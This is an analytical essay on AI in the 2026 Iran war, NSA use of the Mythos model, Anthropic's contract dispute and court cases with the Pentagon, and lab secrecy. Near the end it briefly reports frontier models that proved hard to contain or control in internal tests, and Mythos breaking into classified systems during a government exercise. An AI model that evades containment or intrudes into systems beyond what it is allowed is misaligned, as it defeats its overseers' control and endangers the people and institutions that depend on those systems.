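The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. With Maven's help, they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 American strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Speed helps explain why commanders value these tools. According to the Washington Institute, the head of Air Force special operations said AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence about threats into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

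Claude had been part of Maven since late 2024, but published accounts differ on what it did there. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* said Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti described a smaller role, scanning and summarizing documents. These accounts may differ partly in wording, since a summary that draws attention to a building can lead an officer to target it.

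The US used at least one commercial model besides Claude in the war. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reported that the administration told a court it had used Grok, xAI's model, to enable strikes on Iran. The government was defending Musk's data center in the case, so it had a reason to stress how useful Grok had been.

### The school in Minab

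On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to more than 170. The mission attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. Just Security identified the weapon as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was known to be using in the conflict.

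The building had once been part of a military compound. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarized, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record, so the military's maps still showed a naval facility when the war began.

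Reporters disagree about how much the software contributed. In March, Albergotti cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts and said the compound had probably been on a target list the US military had built over decades. In October, Bloomberg reported, citing people involved in the Pentagon's review, that Maven had recommended the site for the first day and that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes, which relayed the findings, added that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. It described Maven as informing human decisions and did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

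The two accounts are compatible. People put a wrong entry in a database, the software turned it into a recommendation, and officers approved it in a hurry. On this reading, the target came from an old mistake, and Maven helped turn that mistake into a missile strike faster. Albergotti fairly points out in AI's defense that a simple internet search could have found the school, but the military had not set up its systems to make that check. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them.

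As of late November, no public evidence showed that Claude had handled any information about the school. It was also unclear whether Central Command, which ran the campaign, had carried out an optional check of the intelligence behind the target. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings of the Pentagon's investigation. Bloomberg's sources said in October that officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections to release them. The findings were still unpublished more than three weeks after the November 3 elections.

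Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He added that its use there "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human made the final decision. Anthropic also argued in court that it cannot control its models once customers deploy them in classified settings, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. Early writers who treated the builder and the user of advanced AI as one actor had no reason to consider that the builder might never learn what the user did.

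### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, relied on Mythos even though the department had labeled its maker, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The Cairo Review presumed that the agency's reported search for weaknesses in Chinese networks was preparation for future attacks.

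After finding a vulnerability, an attacker still has to write code that exploits it, get that code onto the right machine and avoid detection. Defenders also look for vulnerabilities so they can repair them, and the NSA is responsible for both attack and defense. A report that the agency uses Mythos to find vulnerabilities therefore doesn't show whether it uses the model for attack or defense, although a search of Chinese networks is hard to explain as defense.

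The best evidence of Mythos's power comes from a test on American systems. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (Reuters, 2026) quoted the NSA's chief as saying Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reported a milder account from a US official, who said the model found vulnerabilities in an exercise where the government's own testers play the attacker. Neither account makes clear how much access or help the testers gave Mythos, which matters because a model that starts inside a network has a much easier task than one that must get in from the internet.

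There is less evidence of use against foreign targets. In *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, an article on a Russian security site, Antipov (2026) wrote that the NSA was using Mythos to test the networks of Russia, North Korea and Iran as well as China, but a Russian outlet is a weak source on a secret American program. China's top intelligence official, Chen Yixin, called Mythos a threat to critical infrastructure in September but did not accuse anyone of using it against China, according to Martin (2026) in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. This proves little, because spy agencies often hide what they have detected. It is reasonable to believe that the NSA uses Mythos to search for weaknesses in foreign networks, but no published evidence shows that it has used one to break in.

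### Faster weapons or faster research

Shulman and Armstrong made two claims that need judging separately. The first is that automated weapons do not greatly disturb the balance between leading militaries. The Iran war is only indirect evidence, because Iran's armed forces are far weaker than America's. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days, but Arquilla (2026) judged in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power had failed again, even with AI's help. O'Connor wrote that by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington the target list was mostly exhausted, and that in November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Faster targeting did not produce a quick surrender even from a weaker state, which fits the claim. But no two leading militaries have fought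 each other with these systems, so the verdict is "condition not yet met".

Shulman and Armstrong's other claim, that AI's greatest military effect would be to speed up research, depends on an intelligence explosion. That condition has not been met either. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research inside leading labs, but no state had gained years of military progress in a few months. Maven's success doesn't count against the forecast, because Maven speeds up decisions about existing weapons and the forecast was about inventing new ones.

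How much a faster researcher helps depends on the rest of the work. Suppose AI can speed up a share s of a weapons program by a factor of k, while the remainder, such as building and testing, takes as long as before. The whole program then runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes half of the work 50 times faster, the whole program runs only about twice as fast, and a six-month lead is worth about one year of ordinary progress. If AI speeds up 99 percent of the work by the same factor, the program runs about 34 times faster and the lead is worth almost 17 years. Shulman and Armstrong's argument is therefore strongest for software and, unless AI also transforms manufacturing, weakest for submarines and missiles, which take years to build.

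That makes Mythos more relevant than Maven to their forecast. Searching for unknown flaws is a kind of research, and its results can serve as weapons. If the NSA chief's remark is accurate, a model did in hours what he would have expected to take weeks. But a stolen password or a software flaw does not disarm a nuclear power, and opponents can fix a flaw once they know about it. The forecast would start to look right if a state with the best AI began fielding new kinds of weapons or defenses several years before its rivals could. It would look wrong if AI came to do nearly all research but the leading militaries stayed roughly level.

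## Bargaining between labs and the state

In 2026, while the NSA was using Mythos, its parent department, the Pentagon, was removing Anthropic's models from its own systems and fighting the company in two courts. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik considered takeover, close partnership, and developers who stay hidden or move to a "safe haven" country, but not a lab that publicly refuses a government's demand, sues, and keeps working with other parts of the same government.

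### Hiding, leaving and refusing

Tomasik had doubts about both escape routes, hiding and moving to a safe haven. Hiding becomes harder as surveillance improves, and he thought other countries might act against a safe haven as they act against terrorism abroad. As the industry grew, moving also became harder for practical reasons. A lab that left the United States would have to replace its data centers, obtain licenses for advanced chips and persuade its researchers to move, and it would still want American customers.

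The closest case so far to a frontier lab fleeing its home country is that of Manus, a much smaller startup that makes AI agents. It moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Chinese authorities then began reviewing the sale, so moving had not put the company beyond their reach.

Tomasik wrote only that developers could flee, which is too vague to score as a forecast. A more specific forecast, that a leading lab will leave the country under heavy pressure from its own government, would have been wrong about Anthropic, which came under such pressure in 2026 and stayed.

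Tomasik could easily have imagined a company openly refusing a government demand when he was writing his essay. On February 16, 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused publicly and fought the order in court. Tomasik last revised his essay thirteen days after the order. The FBI dropped the case in March, after an outside party showed it another way into the phone.

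At least one early text allowed for conflicts between labs and the state. Jade Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), treats the state, companies and researchers as separate actors whose goals can clash, and studies how they dealt with one another over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. The conflict over cryptography reached court in 1995, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued the US government over its export rules for encryption software. He won rulings that treated source code as protected speech.

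Haydn Belfield of Cambridge analyzed employee pressure directly in *Activism by the AI Community*, published in early 2020, just too late to count as early writing. He argued that AI workers had unusual bargaining power because employers were competing for a small supply of them. He wrote after the Google protest of 2018, so he deserves credit for seeing that it mattered, but not for predicting it.

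### What each side can do without the other

In their 1981 guide to negotiation, *Getting to Yes*, Roger Fisher and William Ury advised each party to work out its best alternative to an agreement. The better a party would do without a deal, the more easily it can refuse bad terms.

Suppose a defense ministry wants an AI lab to drop two limits from a contract. The invented numbers below show how much each side gains or loses.

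| Outcome | Ministry | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the limits | 100 | 20 |
| Contract without the limits | 110 | −10 |
| No contract, and the ministry uses a rival lab | 70 | 0 |
| No contract, and the ministry also punishes the lab | 70 | −50 |

A contract without limits would hurt the lab because some of its researchers would leave and its customers would trust it less. If the ministry cannot punish anyone, the lab would rather walk away (a payoff of 0) than drop the limits (−10). The ministry would rather accept the limits (100) than use a rival (70), so the limits stay. The ministry would not pay the lab enough to drop them, since the lab would want at least 30 and the ministry would gain only 10.

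Once the state threatens punishment, a lab that refuses loses 50 if the punishment lasts, while a lab that gives in loses 10. But a court may strike the punishment down. If the lab puts the chance of lasting punishment at p, its expected loss from refusing is 50p, which is less than 10 whenever p is below 20 percent. The possibility of a court striking down the punishment can therefore strengthen the lab's bargaining position before any judge has ruled.

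The ministry may have its own reason to refuse. If it expects that accepting one lab's limits will lead other suppliers to demand limits of their own, and it values that harm at 40, the contract with limits is worth only 60 to it, so it prefers the rival at 70. Both sides then give up a contract that would have benefited them if it had been the only one of its kind.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

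Google began supplying software to Project Maven in 2017, and many employees learned of the work early in 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, which began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019.

Fewer than one in twenty of the roughly 85,000 employees of Google's parent, Alphabet, signed, but Google had little to lose by giving in. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, about 35 minutes of Alphabet's revenue that year. Internal emails reportedly predicted that it would grow to $250 million a year, or about 16 hours of revenue. Researchers who could build such systems were scarce and could easily find other jobs.

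The Pentagon also had a good alternative to Google. The protest changed what Google did, but the military lost little because other companies took over the work. Maven grew into the system that American forces used against Iran.

Staff pressure has clearly failed in other cases. Microsoft employees objected in February 2019 to a $479 million contract to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets, but the company kept the contract. In April 2026 Google itself reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful government purpose, although hundreds of employees had urged Pichai to refuse. Refusing had become riskier by then, because the Pentagon had just tried to cut off a company that refused.

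### The demand for all lawful uses

Anthropic and the Pentagon were close partners before their dispute. The Intercept sued to obtain records that, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, show an "intimate relationship" between the military and four labs, including Anthropic. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

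Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These exclusions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see what the military asked Claude to do. While the exclusions were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

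In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not resolve its concern.

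The Pentagon held that the law and elected leaders, not suppliers, should decide how the military operates. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract. An exception for Anthropic would have weakened a rule that was a few weeks old. This resembles the invented example, in which the ministry fears that other suppliers will follow.

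Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said his other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, and keep the Pentagon's partners and other agencies from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

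The two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep and the second implied that the government needed it. Lin later counted this contradiction against the government. As bargaining, though, the threats are consistent, because each made refusing worse for Anthropic.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

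Hegseth's ban on contractors was the most severe of these measures. Anthropic could afford to lose its own Pentagon contract, but it feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone if all the restrictions took effect. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it.

### What the other labs accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard, as xAI already had. OpenAI's published terms on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons largely restated existing American law and Pentagon policy. The company kept its models on cloud servers under its own safeguards, and a few days later it added clearer language about surveillance of Americans.

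OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a message to Anthropic staff that leaked in March. Because the two companies compete, the terms themselves are better evidence than either company's description of them. The Pentagon could accept OpenAI's terms because they gave it nearly everything it wanted from Anthropic. OpenAI's willingness to sign also gave the Pentagon a better alternative to a deal with Anthropic on the day it needed one.

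### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon made its designation formal on March 3 under two different laws, and the company had to challenge each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
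| Interim ruling | March 26: Lin blocked the designation and the wider bans | April 8: the court refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin's March injunction restored the position before February 27 but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and change suppliers by lawful means. The appeals court agreed in April that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the war with Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court balanced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a conflict. As a result, Anthropic could not win new defense contracts for several months but could keep selling to civilian agencies.

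### The case about dependable supply

The government's case begins with commanders' real need to know that a system will work during an operation, when they cannot stop to consult its maker. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports in the court record identified as the capture of Maduro. This made Michael concerned that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood the episode, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

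Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, said in court in March that Anthropic might go beyond complaining and alter the software so that it no longer did what the military expected (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). The evidence did not support the simplest version of this fear, that Anthropic could alter a model it had already delivered, and by summer the government had stopped arguing that it could.

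The better version of the argument concerns the next model, because labs replace their models every few months and the military will want the new ones. Each new model behaves as its maker trained it to. Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer at the hearing in May that AI would be totally different in three months, Axios reported. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each model before using it, but the Justice Department argued that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military cannot check them as it would hardware.

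This argument has force, but much of it applies to every lab. OpenAI or xAI could also train a hidden preference into a new model, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Anthropic differed mainly in announcing what it would not allow. Punishing a supplier for announcing its limits could leave the military worse informed, because it gives other suppliers a reason to keep quiet about their reservations.

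Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that an agency that distrusts a supplier can simply stop buying from it. Congress requires officials to consider such milder measures first. Swingle replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly. Many contractors had also built Claude into their own products, so ending one contract would not have removed it from those.

### The case about retaliation

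Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for what it had said. To win such a claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way regardless of the speech.

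Lin found all three elements. The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo in which Michael attributed the growing risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's arrogance and its "Silicon Valley ideology". Nobody had objected to the exclusions themselves for two years. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here", which suggests he did not believe the company was a saboteur.

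The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused without commenting publicly, and that continued negotiations showed it was indifferent to the company's public statements. Lin concluded instead that the negotiations showed officials were willing to make a deal quietly once they had punished the company in public. She also found that the government had penalized Anthropic without first giving it a hearing, and that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with the company. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

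Four weeks later the appeals court upheld the other designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Katsas reasoned that a company can create a covered risk by training its product to refuse certain tasks, even if it means well, and that the military cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". He accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

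Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She noted that the law mentions manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious interference, and concluded that it was meant to cover deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying and risking the same designation.

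The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest. Lin ruled on a government-wide ban, an order telling contractors not to deal with the company, and the designation under the older law, whose definition is narrower. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the older law. The judges do disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The argument about dependable supply can justify refusing to put Claude in a weapons network, but not making a company that sells boots to the Army stop using Claude in its accounts department.

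### How the dispute stood in late 2026

Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk despite a ruling by Lin (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). He was right in a narrow sense, because the designation under the 2018 law had never lapsed. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

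Meanwhile the Pentagon replaced Claude. Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). But both men had reasons to play down the disruption. The replacement took longer than planned because Claude was built into so many systems, according to a BBC report cited in 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

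Michael also admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever its quarrel with Anthropic. When it issued its ultimatum in February, the Pentagon could not switch suppliers without months of work, so a threat must have looked like a quicker way to get what it wanted. By the fall it had several suppliers, so a refusal by any one of them would have done much less harm.

Anthropic could hold out because the Pentagon supplied little of its income and because Lin blocked the widest penalties within a month. Mythos also helped, because other parts of the government badly wanted it even though the Pentagon had called Anthropic a security risk. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, and ten days later Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials. This interest did not win back the Pentagon's business, but it made a complete break with Washington less likely.

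### Labs that ask for rules

A model in which governments impose rules and labs submit or escape also doesn't easily explain why companies ask for rules. Altman asked for them in his 2015 blog post, before he ran a lab. In 2026 the requests became far more specific, and some came from employees.

On July 28 more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the government to be able to restrain an industry that included their own employers, whereas Google's staff had pressed the company in 2018 to stop helping the government.

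Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law for frontier labs. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A lab might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

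A company can sincerely want a limit that it would not adopt alone. A lab that waits 90 days while its rivals keep going may lose its lead and customers, but a law that makes every lab wait lets each keep its place and gives all of them time for testing. The labs cannot easily arrange this themselves, because an agreement between competitors to slow down could violate antitrust law. They need Congress to impose the limit, and this gives legislators leverage over them.

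David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of this problem in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Large companies may welcome a costly rule because it hurts small ones more. For example, a hypothetical testing program that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales and 25 percent at one with $200 million.

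The charge of self-interest applies to some of Amodei's proposals more than others. Outside testing can burden newcomers, and a compulsory wait could preserve the labs' current ranking. But a government that could stop training runs would do so first at the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Limiting the law to frontier labs would also spare most small firms. A rule can benefit an incumbent and still reduce a danger, so the company's motive does not determine whether Congress should pass it.

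Better evidence for the charge had appeared a month earlier. On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before legislators. It would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which is hard to do for a danger that nobody has seen before. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

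Amodei's public proposals in November sounded stronger than the leaked text. The criticism may have moved him, or he may always have wanted to propose more in public than his lobbyists thought Congress would pass. Either way, safety advocates had unusual leverage because Anthropic attracts staff and customers with its reputation for caution. When these advocates call its position weak, the criticism hurts it more than it would hurt most companies.

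The administration had less reason to bargain. It was already influencing releases through informal requests and voluntary reviews, and a statute would have added published criteria and court review to that process. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which made a law more likely from January 2027, but Trump could still veto one.

### Why a single state and a single firm predict badly

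The early picture of one government facing one developer fits some of these events. Federal agencies began dropping Anthropic on the day of Trump's post, before anyone had made a formal finding. State Department staff received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The other leading labs accepted the Pentagon's terms. A prediction in 2015 that most AI companies would do what the military asked would have been correct.

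The same forecaster would have wrongly predicted what happened to Anthropic after it refused, because no single actor's intentions were enough to predict the result. Hegseth could announce a ban on all business with the company, but a single judge could stop it. His department was removing Anthropic's products while the NSA, which is part of the department, was deploying Mythos. Congress had written two laws with different definitions and sent disputes under them to different courts.

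The companies were not unified internally either. OpenAI took the contract that Anthropic had lost, yet employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists supporting briefs from retired senior officers and technology trade associations. Some of the associations' member companies had nothing to gain from Claude's success, but feared that officials could apply the label used against Anthropic to any supplier that refused a contract term.

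The older forecasts could become more accurate as labs grow more afraid of punishment. In the invented example, a lab refuses only while it thinks the chance of lasting punishment is below 20 percent. Anthropic acted when nobody knew how the courts would apply the 2018 law to an American company. If the September ruling stands, the next lab will have to assume a higher chance of lasting punishment, and more labs will probably comply without a public fight.

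## Whether AI research would become secret

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought most of their dispute in open court. But in the fall of 2026, the NSA was quietly asking labs to stop some of their research and to tell very few people what they had already found.

AI research can become secret in three ways, which need separate assessments because different people make each decision. A company can keep trade secrets so that rivals cannot copy its product. A developer can withhold a dangerous finding that it would otherwise publish, such as a way to break a widely used code. A state can classify research, which makes sharing it with outsiders a crime. The motives often overlap, because a lab that withholds a training method as too dangerous also keeps it from competitors.

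### What the early writers expected

Few early writers worried about trade secrets, because the companies of the time published so much. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom observed that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. He thought the labs had a selfish reason to allow this, because researchers build their reputations by publishing and a lab that forbade it would struggle to hire the best.

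Some writers recommended withholding dangerous findings. In February 2018 Brundage and 25 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which advised researchers to assess risks before publishing in sensitive areas and to consider offering models through a central service instead of giving them away. That November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, made its new research private by default.

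The early texts contain more suspicions about state secrecy than predictions of it. Tomasik said the US military might already be secretly ahead in AI. Shulman and Armstrong thought inspectors would struggle to verify an arms control treaty, which implies that a state could cheat with a hidden project. Allen and Chan warned in 2017 that thieves might obtain cyberweapons by copying military and intelligence AI systems.

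The clearest forecast came from OpenAI. In its April 2018 charter, the lab said it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected to share more research on safety, policy and standards.

OpenAI's leaders had discussed this privately two years earlier. In January 2016 Musk forwarded them an email that linked to Slate Star Codex's essay against making AI open. Ilya Sutskever, the lab's research director, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI released the exchange in 2024, during a legal fight with Musk.

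### Openness and the race

Bostrom's main argument is that sharing algorithms would keep more competitors near the front, because they would then differ mainly in computing power and data. In his example, a team needs six more months to make a finished system safe. A team with a year's lead can take that time, but a team with a one-month lead could do so only by letting a less careful rival pass it. A close race also puts a team at a disadvantage if its safety methods make its system slower or less capable.

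Openness has an advantage too, since a small group is less likely to monopolize the benefits of AI when many others can build it. A footnote in Bostrom's paper contains a simple model of how secrecy favors large groups. Suppose AI needs k key ideas and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. In y years, a group of n researchers finds all of them with probability

(1 − e^(−rny))^k

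With invented values of r = 0.05, y = 10 and k = 5, a lone researcher succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, and a group of ten succeeds about 97 percent of the time. If everybody has shared ideas and only one is still missing (k = 1), the lone researcher's chance rises to 39 percent and the group's to 99 percent. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out the cost of compute.

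He also connected openness with nationalization. If a lab is open about what its systems can do, officials can tell when to step in and which project to target. Sharing its science and code makes a takeover less useful, because the knowledge has already spread to other organizations and countries.

These are conditional forecasts about what openness would cause. Bostrom advised sharing safety techniques, goals and governance arrangements freely, and taking more care with capabilities and code. He also noted that a project could start out open and become closed later, but that nobody could then treat its early openness as a promise to share the rewards. He did not predict that labs would become less open, so the fact that they did is not evidence that he forecast well.

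### How the labs stopped publishing

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in June 2017. OpenAI used it a year later for its first GPT model and eventually became one of Google's most serious competitors. This is the effect Bostrom described, in which shared science narrows the gap between rivals.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, training data sources and the compute used. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left all of this out, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share so openly. According to The Washington Post, Google told its researchers in February 2023 to publish papers only after the company had turned the work into products. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying the publication of strategic papers on generative AI by six months.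 Stanford researchers grade large developers on what they disclose. The average score was 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025, although the researchers changed their criteria in between.

The forecast in OpenAI's charter was correct, including the part about safety research, which the labs continued to publish in large amounts. But it deserves limited credit, because OpenAI was predicting its own behavior. The charter also gave only part of the reason, because it left out competition. The exceptions were mostly Chinese labs that kept publishing methods and model weights, though in October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on some AI technology.

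Secrecy did not give the leaders much time to slow down. By some estimates, the best Chinese models were about 90 days behind American ones in late 2026, half the time the careful team in Bostrom's example needs. Ideas still spread when researchers changed jobs, as Bostrom had noted, and rivals could learn from a model's answers. The gap might have been even smaller if American labs had kept publishing.

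### Models and evidence kept inside the labs

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed their companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, while Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

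A lab can also release a model but restrict who can use some of its abilities. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

These practices partly match the expectation that developers would withhold dangerous work. In 2026, however, the labs publicly justified restricting models mainly by the risk that people would misuse them. The employees' fears about containment are closer to what the early writers had in mind, but a lab may delay a product for many reasons, including cost.

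A case from early November shows how hard it is to separate caution from commercial interest. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

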